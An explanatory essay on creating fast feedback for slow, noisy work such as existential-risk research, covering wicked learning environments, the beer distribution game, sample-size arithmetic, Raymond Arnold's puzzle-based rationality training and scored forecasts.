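# Building short feedback loops for slow, poorly measured problems

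## Why long delays and noisy outcomes prevent learning

A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting the next action. People learn most practical skills this way. A cook tastes the sauce and adds salt, and a programmer runs the code and fixes the line that failed. Some work provides almost no such feedback, because the results that matter arrive decades later, depend heavily on chance, or are never seen. This is true to some degree of long-range science funding and of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). Building short feedback loops means finding a quicker signal for such work. The main candidates are practice puzzles with known answers, forecasts of near-term events, and early measurements that stand in for late ones. Much of the recent debate about them arose among people working on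 AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

An archer sees where each arrow lands within a second or two and can shoot a hundred in an afternoon, so if most of them drift left, she knows what to change. A programme officer at a foundation, choosing research to lower the risk of extinction this century, can't learn this way. Each grant runs for years, and any effect on the risk comes later still, mixed with the effects of wars, elections, other people's research and luck. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with a grant having helped, done nothing or done slight harm.

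Raymond Arnold, who designs forum software, argues in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that hard things are hard because their feedback loops are bad, and that research to reduce existential risk has some of the worst. He writes that the most respected researchers in AI alignment still disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, what counts as progress, and in many cases what good thinking about it would look like. Young sciences have such disagreements anyway, so this is weak evidence that feedback is missing, but people seldom need to argue about what counts as success in activities with clear feedback, such as archery.

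### Speed, noise and richness

A reader replying to Arnold's post proposed comparing feedback loops by at least three properties. Speed is the time between an action and its result. Noise is the part of an outcome due to chance or outside causes rather than the quality of the decision. High-frequency traders get their results almost at once but struggle to find any signal in them, so learning can be slow even when feedback is fast. Richness is the amount of information in each result. Someone who messages a stranger on a dating site learns whether the stranger replied and what they wrote, while someone talking to a stranger in person can also observe their tone and expression from moment to moment.

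People can improve each property of a feedback loop separately. The same reader describes forecasting as having a slow loop that gives rather little information, since months may pass before a question resolves and the answer is usually yes or no. Forecasters who wrote down their reasoning beforehand learn much more from that answer, because they can check each step of the argument.

The programme officer has trouble with all three. Her results take decades, outside causes obscure the effects of her grants, and the final result shows only whether humanity survived, not which grants contributed. People usually deal with this by using a proxy, something they can measure now in place of a goal they can't. She might count published papers, or ask outside experts to rate each project after a year. The well-known risk is Goodharting, which means pursuing the proxy in a way that breaks its link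 with the goal. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A foundation that rewards paper counts will probably get more papers, but they may be less substantial.

### Kind and wicked environments

Even a reasonably fast, clear and rich feedback loop can mislead people whose own actions cause the outcome they predict. Early in the 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making a diagnosis. The patients then developed typhoid because he was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his fingers. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retold this story, from the medical author Lewis Thomas, in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*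 to show how experience can mislead. The results were clear and matched the physician's prediction every time, so more practice would only have made him more confident.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth had used the same case in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind learning environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it ties each outcome to the judgement that led to it. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, pointed out that wicked environments can lead people to trust responses that are badly wrong, which is worse than leaving them ignorant.

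Hogarth and his co-authors later made the distinction more precise by separating the setting in which a person gets information (the learning setting) from the setting in which the person uses it (the target setting). Standard statistical inference assumes that both are random samples from one population. In ordinary experience they may not be, and what matters is how well the two settings match. The running example is a personnel manager who uses a test score to choose between job candidates.

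| How the settings relate | What it means for the hiring manager | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance, with some scatter | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks part of the target | The manager never sees how low scorers would have done, because the firm did not hire them | Wicked |
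| The target covers only part of the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Wicked |
| They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New hires get excellent mentors, whose help makes the test look better than it is | Wicked |
| They share nothing | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the work | Wicked |

Random error counts as kind, although Hogarth and colleagues concede that a very noisy kind environment can leave a person predicting worse than some wicked ones do. Random errors tend to cancel as cases accumulate, so a patient observer can get past them, whereas a systematic mismatch can persist through any number of cases. The physician, for example, would have learned the same false lesson from his thousandth patient as from his first.

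Delay and noise leave long-horizon work with few cases to learn from, and those few are a selected sample. A foundation sees what became of the projects it funded, but seldom what would have become of those it rejected. Similarly, people can study only the past dangers that humanity survived. An early setback can also stop learning altogether. Managers who drop a new process after an immediate bad result never find out whether it would have worked in the end, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. Slow projects are prone to it because their costs usually show before their benefits.

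People do not reliably correct for these gaps. They assume by default that the target setting will look like the learning setting. This assumption takes little mental effort, and even someone who knows that observations are missing has no clear rule for filling them in.

### Two conditions for trusting a judgement

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying failures of intuitive judgement in experiments, while Gary Klein had looked for ways to get executives to rely on expert intuition. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what follows and the person has had a real opportunity to learn those regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable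 guide. An environment can be regular enough even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, luck decides many hands, but good play still raises the chance of winning.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, used much the same pair of conditions to explain why only some experts earn their reputations. Weather forecasters are remarkably well calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in studies of judgement more generally are typically right about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% confident. Early studies found practising clinical psychologists no better than psychology students at diagnosis, and political pundits do only marginally better than novices at predicting events. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns within 24 hours whether it rained, by a fixed definition of rain, while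 a clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether the patient had the condition.

Either condition can be missing while the other holds. People who try to predict changes in share prices get abundant, exact and rapid feedback, but they can learn little from it because the changes are close to random. Emergency physicians work on problems that cues do predict, but they see a patient's immediate response and not the long-term result, and any later news also reflects other treatment and the patient's own behaviour. Larrick and Feiler's example of the kindest environment is a video game, which has regular rules, obvious cues, instant results and a fresh start after every fatal mistake.

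Faster feedback helps only where there are regular patterns to learn, and there are no past cases of human extinction from which to judge how regular its causes are.

### Experiments with delayed results

Weather and politics differ in much more than the speed of their feedback, so comparisons between professions leave doubt about how much that speed matters. Laboratory tasks remove some of this doubt. The best known is the beer distribution game, a board game that teachers at MIT had used for nearly three decades when *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed it as an experiment. *Management Science* published the study in 1989.

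Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much the public wants. The public wants four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week until the game ends.

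Sterman collected results from 48 games with 192 players, including MIT students and business executives. He kept the 11 games, with 44 players, whose handwritten records were accurate enough to use. As a benchmark, he simulated a simple ordering rule at its best settings, with the same limited information the players had. The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. Orders grew as they moved up the supply chain. A rise of four cases a week at the shop became, on average, a peak of 32 cases a week at the factory. Players ran out of beer, ordered frantically, and then had far too much when the deliveries came.

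To find the fault, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

An order cannot fall below zero. The number α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make good each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 0 ignores that beer and keeps ordering more to cover the same shortfall until deliveries arrive. The best value of β was 1, but the average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of what they had ordered. One factory manager, with α = 0.65 and β = 0, ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before the first delivery arrived. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory later held 69 cases in stock.

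After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customer demand had been. Most drew it rising from four cases to a peak of between 12 and 40, then collapsing. They blamed the customers for their losses and thought better demand forecasts would help. When they saw the true pattern, some refused to believe it. Few suggested that their own ordering had caused the swings. Sterman concluded that feedback about outcomes may not be enough, because players who blame customers for the swings will try to improve their forecasts instead of changing how they order.

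Players had exact weekly figures for their own stock, so hidden or random results cannot explain the failure. But the study could not measure whether people improve with repetition, because each team played only one game of about 36 weeks. The four players' decisions also disrupted one another's results, and every game had the same built-in delays, so there was no version with shorter ones for comparison.

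In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people manage a stock at a computer. Each action changed the stock directly and also had a side effect on the disturbance that kept pushing the stock off target. Diehl varied how strong the side effect was and how long it took to appear. People performed worse when the side effect was stronger, in either direction, but he could not show that the length of the delay had any effect. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) examined both factors again and reported that performance fell as delays lengthened and side effects grew stronger.

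The evidence that side effects do harm is therefore more consistent than the evidence for delay, which is probably harmful too but depends more on the task. The delays in these games are also simulated weeks that pass in minutes. A thirty-year delay involves forgetting, staff changes and a changed world, none of which occur in a laboratory game.

### How many outcomes it takes

Noise has a price that anyone can calculate. Suppose that a planner repeatedly chooses between two options and that time eventually shows which was better. A planner with some skill chooses correctly 60% of the time. A planner with none is right 50% of the time, like a coin. The question is how long a record has to be before it separates them, by the usual standards of research: a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (in either direction), and an 80% chance of detecting the skill if it exists. The number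 of resolved decisions is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The top of the fraction reflects how much the results vary because of luck, and the bottom is the gap in skill. Because the formula squares the fraction, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

| Planner's true success rate | Resolved decisions needed | Time at one a week | Time at two a year |
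|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 15 years | about 390 years |
| 60% | 194 | under 4 years | 97 years |
| 70% | 47 | 11 months | about 24 years |

These times assume that each result arrives promptly. If every decision takes ten years to resolve, the wait is ten years longer. Comparing two planners takes about 388 decisions from each, more than comparing one planner with a coin flip, because luck affects both planners' records.

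A planner who makes two decisions a year has 20 results after ten years. With a 60% success rate, she can expect to get 12 right. Someone deciding by coin flip has a one-in-four chance of doing at least that well, and the skilled planner has about the same chance of getting ten or fewer right. A foundation that promoted people on such records would often promote the wrong ones. The planner would also struggle to judge her own methods, since she cannot easily tell a habit that works from one that coincided with a good run.

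The calculation treats each result only as right or wrong. A planner who also learns how far off she was, or which assumption failed, gets more from each case and would need fewer cases. People can also pool their experience. Larrick and Feiler describe how groups learn things that no individual could safely or quickly find out alone, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, and how medical students start from thousands of past studies. If 97 planners used the same method and each made two comparable decisions in a year, together they would have the 194 cases once the results were in. This would test the method but provide little information about any one planner, and it would work only where the outcomes eventually become visible.

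### A change of one in a million

No such pool exists for extinction. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10% and that a research project lowers it by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%. If the catastrophe means extinction, the project saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Many funders would consider that good value, but no outcome could reveal the effect. Suppose an observer starts the century giving a 50% chance that the project works as described and a 50% chance that it does nothing. If humanity survives, the observer should raise the first probability only to 50.00003%. To detect the effect by counting catastrophes, at the same standards as before, the observer would need about 1.4 trillion histories with the project and as many without it.

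Asking forecasters does not solve this problem. Suppose one panel is told that the project will go ahead, another is told that it will not, and each estimates the risk. The project changes the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If individual estimates scatter by about five percentage points around the panel's average, each panel would need about 39 billion members to detect the difference. A prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, has a similar problem because traders would earn too little from correcting the price. A trader who noticed that a contract priced at 10 cents was wrong by this amount could hope to gain only 0.001% over a century.

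These figures are illustrative, and a project might have a far larger effect. A reduction of a full percentage point, from 10% to 9%, would be enormous, and panels of about 400 forecasters each could detect it. But this would measure only the forecasters' beliefs about the project, which might be mistaken. Checking those beliefs against outcomes would still take about 13,500 histories with the project and as many without it, and there is only one history.

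### Training a person and steering a project

Quicker feedback has to replace the missing result, and it can be used in two different ways, for training or for steering. In training, a person practises on tasks with quick answers to improve the judgement they bring to work whose results they can't see. In steering, a quick measurement is used to decide what happens to the project itself. For example, a programme officer is training when she works through logic puzzles to catch her own overconfidence, and steering when she cuts a project's budget because its first-year results were weak.

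Training and steering depend on different conditions. Training depends on transfer, which means that a skill learned in the exercise carries over to the real problem. The puzzles need not involve extinction or tell the officer anything about her grants. Steering depends on a proxy that moves with the distant goal, and it can work even if nobody's judgment improves. In the terms of Hogarth's later account, the learning setting is a set of exercises for training and the project's own early record for steering. The target is distant in both cases, and either learning setting can fail to match it while the other succeeds. One activity may also serve both purposes. From a missed forecast about a project's progress, the forecaster can learn that she is too optimistic, and the funder can learn that the project is behind.

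There is some direct evidence that people can learn from a kind environment that someone has built. Hogarth and colleagues report experiments in which people watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another before estimating probabilities. They were quite accurate, and confident, on problems that people typically get wrong. But the questions were about the process they had watched, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit would carry over to an unfamiliar problem.

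Arnold holds that people can learn to think better even in fields with poor feedback, provided they become good at inventing feedback loops and then practise hard. He wants better loops in both practice exercises and daily work. Advocates of forecasting want researchers to commit to predictions about the next year or two and keep score. Others prefer to measure an early result that tends to go with the late one. A critic who replied to Arnold's post objects that feedback loops suit engineering, where people know what they are aiming at, and that putting feedback first does harm in a science as young as alignment. The disagreement is sharpest over experiments on present-day AI systems, which produce results fairly quickly. Researchers differ on how much they can learn from those results about an event that has never happened and that people may have to get right on the first try.

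## Training on puzzles with quick answers

Unlike long-range work, a good puzzle gives an answer within hours, and luck has little effect on the result. The programme officer would need 97 years of grant decisions to collect 194 results. She could collect as many in about eight working weeks by doing five one-hour puzzles a day, although they would measure her skill at puzzles, not at choosing grants.

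Raymond Arnold built a training programme around this idea, starting with puzzles. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, he calls the feedback loop itself "the primary product". He wants trainees to get better at telling whether their thinking works, and treats solving puzzles correctly as a way to get there.

### The case for inventing feedback

People usually learn a hard skill by copying experts. Nobody has yet solved the problems Arnold cares about most, so there are no proven experts to copy. Researchers have to come up with new ways of thinking, and they need some kind of feedback to check which ones work.

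A lack of feedback also affects which problems people choose. In *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”* (2024), Arnold worries that newcomers to AI alignment drift into interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) or evaluating models because that work at least gives them results. If they could create feedback on more theoretical questions, they would be freer to choose a problem for its importance.

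Puzzles are a reasonable place to start because a two-hour puzzle calls for the same kinds of small judgements that come up many times in a ten-year project, such as whether an approach has reached a dead end or an assumption needs checking. Someone who makes these judgements badly in a puzzle, with plenty of time and a guaranteed solution, has reason to doubt the ones she makes in research.

Practice can also expose a mistaken idea of how a skill works, because someone who practises without improving has probably misunderstood what the skill consists of. Arnold credits this point to Romeo Stevens, another forum member, who observed that people with a working model of a skill often improve very quickly when they practise.

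Arnold thought earlier training schemes lacked a good check of this kind. To him, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques in workshops, seemed to judge its success by whether participants valued the workshop and whether they later did impressive things. But people can enjoy a workshop that teaches them little, and later achievements take years and depend on many other things.

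These arguments are reasons to think better feedback would be valuable, but they aren't evidence that people can create it for problems like extinction. Arnold presented the claim that they can as a bold prediction.

### Five elements and three loops

Arnold's programme has five elements:

1. Practise on hard problems in a variety of fields, at the edge of your ability, where you can tell how well you did.
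2. After checking each answer, work out how you could have thought about the problem better.
3. Find or design better exercises that are closer to your real goals and still have something to teach you.
4. Look for better feedback in your main job, where problems are vaguer and take longer.
5. Try some things that seem helpful even if you can't explain why.

He thinks some earlier training leaned too heavily on the last of these, but he doesn't want to drop it.

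The elements form three nested loops. In the innermost loop, a trainee solves a puzzle, reflects on it and picks another that she expects to learn from. In the middle loop, she checks whether she is getting better at the puzzles. In the outermost loop, she checks whether she is getting better at her job and which exercises would help most with that.

The wider loops can reveal failures that the innermost one doesn't. Reflection may produce satisfying insights that don't help with the next puzzle, and a trainee may become excellent at puzzles without getting better at choosing grants. But the widest loop depends on results from the job, so for a long time a programme officer can judge only whether she seems to be improving.

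Trainees also get signals while working on a puzzle, such as a sense of being stuck or of being on to something. Arnold warns against relying on these feelings alone. Once trainees know the answer, they check which of their hunches were right, and so learn how far to trust them.

### From concrete to relevant

Exercises with the clearest answers tend to be furthest from the real work. Arnold describes a scale from concrete but remote exercises to relevant but vague ones. The series that grew out of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* covers both ends, with physics puzzles as the concrete example and cruxy predictions, whose outcomes would change what the predictor does, as the vaguer one.

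| Activity | When the result comes | Connection to the real work |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz that tests calibration | Seconds | Remote |
| A physics puzzle | An hour or two | Some of the same reasoning |
| A short research project | About a week | Closer |
| Cruxy predictions about one's own plans | Often weeks or months | Close |
| The main job | Years, or never | It is the real work |

Arnold thought CFAR had started from a vague goal and taken only a step or two towards something measurable, because it feared Goodharting. He instead started with physics puzzles, to prove that he could get good at anything at all, and planned to work up to vaguer exercises later.

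Arnold's first workshops changed his mind. Participants would give a few days to the training but not several months, so they needed something they could use at work soon. After the puzzles, he asked them which job skills they wanted to improve and what exercises might help. If they couldn't think of an exercise, he asked whether they could at least build more reflection into their working day. He now thinks training works best when it starts from both the puzzles and the job, and fills the gap between them with a series of exercises, each a little vaguer and more relevant to the job than the last.

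### Thinking Physics

*Thinking Physics* is a textbook that teaches through questions. Each page describes a situation, and the reader chooses what happens next from several answers. Most questions need little mathematics, but people with some physics education still find many of them hard. Arnold's *Exercise: Solve “Thinking Physics”* (2023) describes his way of using the book.

A question in this style might ask whether the hole in a metal ring grows, shrinks or stays the same size when the ring heats up. The solver thinks alone for about 20 minutes and then talks to a partner for another 20. She keeps going until she is 95% confident, which Arnold uses as a rough sign that she has no major confusion left. She then writes down a probability for every possible answer.

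Suppose she gives up before reaching the target and writes 60% for shrinking, 30% for staying the same and 10% for growing. She checks the answer and learns that the hole grows, because heating enlarges every part of the ring in proportion. Because she wrote down all three numbers, she can see that she ranked the right answer last, which suggests a deeper misunderstanding than if it had been a close second.

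She and her partner spend the last 20 minutes on how they could have thought about the puzzle better. She may realise she pictured the metal swelling into the hole. It would have helped to imagine cutting the ring open and straightening it into a bar, which would get longer. She might also notice that she was tired, or that she avoided part of the problem because it was unpleasant. She grades herself partly on whether she got the answer right, but mainly on whether she learned something new about how to think.

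In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), Arnold recalls that on his first attempt he tried several approaches, built models and made estimates, and felt productive throughout, but got the wrong answer. His study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one.

After two weeks of practice, Arnold tested himself on five questions and got one wrong. He had hoped to get them all right, but he considered himself significantly better than when he started. Five questions are too few to show how accurate he had become. Someone who is right 95% of the time would miss at least one in five about 23% of the time, and someone who is right half the time would get at least four right about 19% of the time. He also gave no comparable score from before the training.

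He had originally expected to need six to eight weeks, so the test came early. It also measured only improvement at the puzzles themselves, which is the middle loop.

### Baba Is You

*Baba Is You* is a puzzle video game in which the rules of each level appear as words that the player can push around the screen. People normally learn it by moving things and watching what happens. Arnold's exercise forbids this. The player has to solve the level on paper first, because he wants to train people for problems where they can't experiment or have to get it right on the first try. *Exercise: Planmaking* takes two to three hours and has these steps:

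1. Choose an unfamiliar level and study the screen without moving. Note every detail that might matter, and make two or three guesses about how each unfamiliar object will behave.
2. Write a complete plan as a series of steps, with one or two backup plans. If you get stuck, spend ten minutes listing at least ten ways of getting unstuck.
3. Give each step a probability of going as expected, and ask what else might happen. If one of these surprises looks more likely than the plan, change the plan. Then write down the probability that the whole plan will work.
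4. Carry out the plan.
5. If it fails, think again and write another. After three serious attempts, play the level in the normal way.
6. Spend ten minutes on what you learned, including how you could have reached the key idea sooner and whether it applies to other problems.

Writing down a probability for each step makes it harder to overrate a long plan. If a plan has five independent steps, each 90% likely to work, the chance that all of them work is 59%.

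Asking about surprises serves a different purpose, which is to help people use what they already know about how a plan could fail. They often overlook some of this when making the plan, and Arnold has found that just asking how they expect it to turn out can bring it to mind. They can then fix the plan before it fails.

Arnold published the exercise after testing it on about six people, including himself, and said he did not know whether the skills would carry over to the problems he cared about.

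One later participant, who runs a policy organisation, worked on a level alone and was still stuck after going through the planning steps twice. After half an hour of ordinary play, the participant tried another level with a partner, and they found the solution in the first round. The participant thought the exercise clarified a vague planning method they already used at work. The extra play, the partner and the change of level could each explain the better result.

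### Nine wrong predictions

Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise with Arnold, each in a separate session. Two were new to the game and completed the first few levels without much trouble before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and continued from about where he had left off.

Each of them studied the level and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. They admitted they wouldn't normally have found the assumption likely, but gave it a probability of about 70%. They tried a plan based on it, and the plan failed. Each then did the same with a second doubtful assumption and a third, again giving them probabilities of about 70%. One researcher lowered a single estimate to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong.

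If each prediction had really had a 70% chance of coming true, and the nine had been independent, the chance of all nine failing would have been

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002

or about two in 100,000. Allowing for the estimate of 60% raises this only to about 2.6 in 100,000.

That figure overstates the evidence. The nine predictions came from three people playing the same game under the same instructions, and the levels may have misled all of them in similar ways. If the three had to succeed or fail together, the trial amounts to a single run of three misses, with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The repeated misses are still hard to excuse, because someone whose first assumption has just failed should be less sure of the second.

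The trial also can't show that such assumptions are always wrong, because people who were right 28% of the time would still miss nine in a row about once in 20 trials. Arnold had no comparison group, such as researchers from other fields, so he couldn't tell whether alignment researchers are worse at this than anyone else. His girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and saw similar results, including failures of plans that people had been 90% sure would work.

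The researchers' reasoning had some merit in a puzzle, because the designer has made sure that the level has a solution. If they had ruled out every other route, the remaining one would have been a good bet, but they probably mistook the only route they could see for the only one there was. The same reasoning is weaker for a research problem, which may have no solution.

Arnold later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of them more pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One wrote a correct plan on the first try. Another's plan was wrong, but they had given it a suitably low probability of success.

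A third, whom he calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance. Bob expected surprises, but each attempt turned out to contain errors of a kind he hadn't foreseen. If all three attempts failed, as this implies, the estimates were still reasonable, since three attempts with a 50% chance will all fail one time in eight. But Bob left the session shaken and unsure whether long-term planning was possible at all.

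The second group's experience, its pessimism, the choice of levels or chance could explain the difference. Neither trial compared people before and after training, so the results are a reason to practise but not evidence that practice works. Arnold also cautions against treating the results as a failure rate for research plans. Puzzles are designed to mislead people more than reality usually does, but they also have a small world, a clear question and a definite answer, which are rare in real science.

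### The programme after 2023

In comments on his original post, Arnold wrote that if after six months the approach hadn't produced a much better set of exercises than the physics puzzles, he would regard it as failing and probably give up. He soon shelved the full-time version because his colleagues wanted to concentrate on their forum, he had no co-founder, and most of the people he wanted to train couldn't commit the time. He started a part-time practice club instead.

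In *Raemon’s Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club* (2023), Arnold, who posts as Raemon, wrote that other people should start paying attention once he had quickly learned several new skills. He reported that after two months he had not yet done so. Another participant pointed out that the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson reserved the term "deliberate practice" for training methods already known to work. Ericsson called focused practice without such a method "purposeful practice", which is what Arnold would almost always be doing.

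One of his projects was *Downwell*, a reflex game about falling down a well, which he had struggled with for years. He watched recordings of himself in slow motion, noted what caused each injury and practised small parts of the game separately. A month later he felt he had learned many specific skills, but he wasn't reliably better at the game. He suspected that how tired he was each day affected his performance more than anything he had learned. If he was right, noise can hide a month's progress even when feedback is immediate, as it is in *Downwell*.

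The six months ended in February 2024, when Arnold published *Rationality Research Report*. Apart from the club, he had done little until the last six weeks. He still believed in practice but admitted that it was exhausting and used up his best working hours. He had needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at *Thinking Physics*, and 30 to 50 hours over several months to do the same at a video game. He began looking for skills that people could learn in about a week and use right away.

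Arnold settled on the skill of making plans ten times better than one's current plans. The trainee writes at least five plans for a goal, examines the assumptions behind each, roughly estimates their value and improves them. She also has to be willing to drop her favourite, which Arnold thought might be the hardest part. So far he had tried this on himself and two other people. He combined it with puzzles of about three hours each, in fields as different as possible, so that trainees would learn to approach new problems in general. He had also tried graduate-level science questions and an exercise in finding a bug in a program without running it.

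By his own standard, this was a partial success at best. He had more exercises, in more fields, and a clearer idea of a good test, which would involve several hours of work on confusing problems from different fields. But no comparison showed that the new exercises were much better than the physics puzzles. The standard was also fairly easy to meet, since it concerned the quality of the exercises and not whether anyone thought better after doing them.

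Arnold also saw that, because he was designing both the training and the tests, he might just teach people to pass his tests. He suggested that someone else write questions in fields he knew nothing about. He planned to judge the project partly by whether people would pay enough to cover its staff. Payment would show that customers valued the training, as CFAR's participants had valued its workshops, but not necessarily that it worked.

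Later in 2024, after a year of work, Arnold wrote in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* that he had not yet achieved an outcome he could point to and say "okay this clearly helps". This is a more demanding standard than the six-month criterion, and he continued the work without having met it.

That September, in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), he listed the skills he had found most useful both in exercises and in his job. Some were simple, such as taking naps and using paper or spreadsheets to hold details that don't fit in one's head. Another was working backwards from the goal. In *Baba Is You* he had wasted a lot of time moving whatever was easy to move, and did better when he first worked out what the last steps of a solution had to be. He also recommended having at least three plans, because a person with only one can easily miss signs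 that it will fail.

He also learned to recognise real understanding. Early on, he checked an answer when he felt fairly sure and had run out of things to try, and he was wrong more often than right. Later he waited until any other answer would have surprised him. He still made mistakes, but he could tell when part of his explanation was vague. The list is one person's account of what helped him, and most of it is familiar advice.

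By the end of 2024, Arnold was applying the training to his own work. *The “Think It Faster” Exercise* (2024) opens with an example. He had spent three days designing a page where authors could review definitions of jargon that an AI system had written for their posts. His colleague Oliver Habryka looked at the page and produced a much better design in 20 minutes.

The exercise helps the trainee learn from such moments. She lists the steps she took, then the fewest steps an impossibly clever person could have taken. She removes steps from the first list and adds steps to the second until the shorter route seems achievable. Then she asks what skill or principle would have led her to that route, and where she could use it in the coming week. Arnold concluded that he should have identified everything the page had to do before making trade-offs between features.

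The short route is much easier to find after seeing the answer, and Arnold says the hard part is using a lesson in time. On another project, he spent days on elaborate instructions for an AI model, then found that a very simple version worked better. He made a note to try the simple thing first. The next day, he and his colleagues tried something elaborate on another problem before realising that the simple approach would work.

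In February 2025 Arnold was still insisting publicly that deliberate practice is real. One supporter argued that researchers lose almost nothing by spending time on training, because many of them do their current work mainly to avoid harder problems that they lack the skill to solve. This assumes that their current work is useless, which is hard to know in a field with so little feedback.

By then, Arnold's main test was whether people became fluent enough in a skill to use it in their jobs. He thought this mattered more to them than a randomised trial, which would show only what works on average. After two years with the "Think It Faster" exercise, he reported that most of the benefit came from a five-minute version he did about three times a week, with an assistant reminding him of his habits. The exercise produced interesting results during workshops, but he suspected it did less for participants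 in the long run because they had nothing to keep the habit going. He felt he came up with many more ideas than before he started, but acknowledged he had gained little new evidence for this.

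## Getting forecasts scored before the distant event

Arnold's puzzles train a person without addressing the distant question. Forecasters address the question itself by asking for a probability and scoring it once the answer is known. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts, with lower scores being better. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Honest forecasts score better on average. If she believes the chance is 80%, she can expect an average of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain of rain.

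A forecast about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Tetlock is a psychologist who has studied superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The three think parts of a long-range judgement can still be scored now. Forecasters can predict a near-term event that bears on a decision or on the distant question, predict what other good forecasters will say, or predict the outcome of a past event when they don't already know it.

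### Predictions that would change a plan

People who make predictions about their own work tend to start with what they can easily observe. In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024), Arnold recommends starting with the decision and identifying what would change it, even if only vaguely at first, before working out how to observe that.

Ten days before running a workshop on planning, Arnold and a colleague each wrote down predictions about it. The colleague asked, for example, whether a participant would, in the next six months, set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm about a problem. Arnold realised the answer wouldn't affect his plans, because he expected a first workshop to have many faults. He would change course if nobody would pay for the training or if his boss thought he should stop. So he made willingness to pay the main question on the feedback form, and decided to advertise a sign-up form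 for future workshops to measure demand. The colleague thought money would be easy to find and was more worried about whether the training worked, so a prediction that mattered to one of them could be irrelevant to the other's decisions.

The same method applies to a research plan. Suppose a biologist wants to reduce pandemic risk and plans to spend two years developing a way to detect unknown viruses in sewage. Her main alternative is to work on air filters for public buildings. If she starts from what is easy to observe, she might predict that she will publish a paper within a year (80%) and collect samples from five cities (90%). She could score both predictions, but she would continue with the sewage project whatever the results.

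She would switch to air filters if she knew that the warning wouldn't come before hospitals noticed the outbreak, because a later warning wouldn't be useful. She doesn't expect a new virus this winter, but she does expect flu, so she makes a forecast about that. She writes down a 40% chance that by 1 March the method will have detected flu in at least three of the five cities two weeks before hospital admissions rose.

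Suppose she values the sewage project at 10 if the method is fast enough and at 2 if it isn't, and the air filters at 5. If she chose today, she would pick sewage, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. If she runs the flu trial first, the expected value rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The trial is worth 1.8, minus its cost. The prediction about the paper is worth nothing for this decision because no result would change her choice.

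Stating a probability can also help before any result arrives. While drafting his post, Arnold asked himself what effect he expected it to have, and realised he didn't expect many readers to act on it. So he added a direct request that they stop and make a few predictions straight away.

However, the biologist's score is based on flu, so she is still assuming that a method that detects flu quickly will also quickly detect a virus nobody has seen, and that officials would act on the warning. Real plans also take a long time to produce results, so Arnold suggests practising on unfamiliar turn-based video games.

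Arnold presented the technique as promising but not yet clearly valuable, and noted that fewer than half of the promising ideas he had tracked had worked out. By 2026 he had concluded that most of the immediate benefit comes from finding the crux, and that the extra work of making it precise enough to score is worthwhile only in the long run. If so, much of the value may come from thinking harder about plans rather than from the score.

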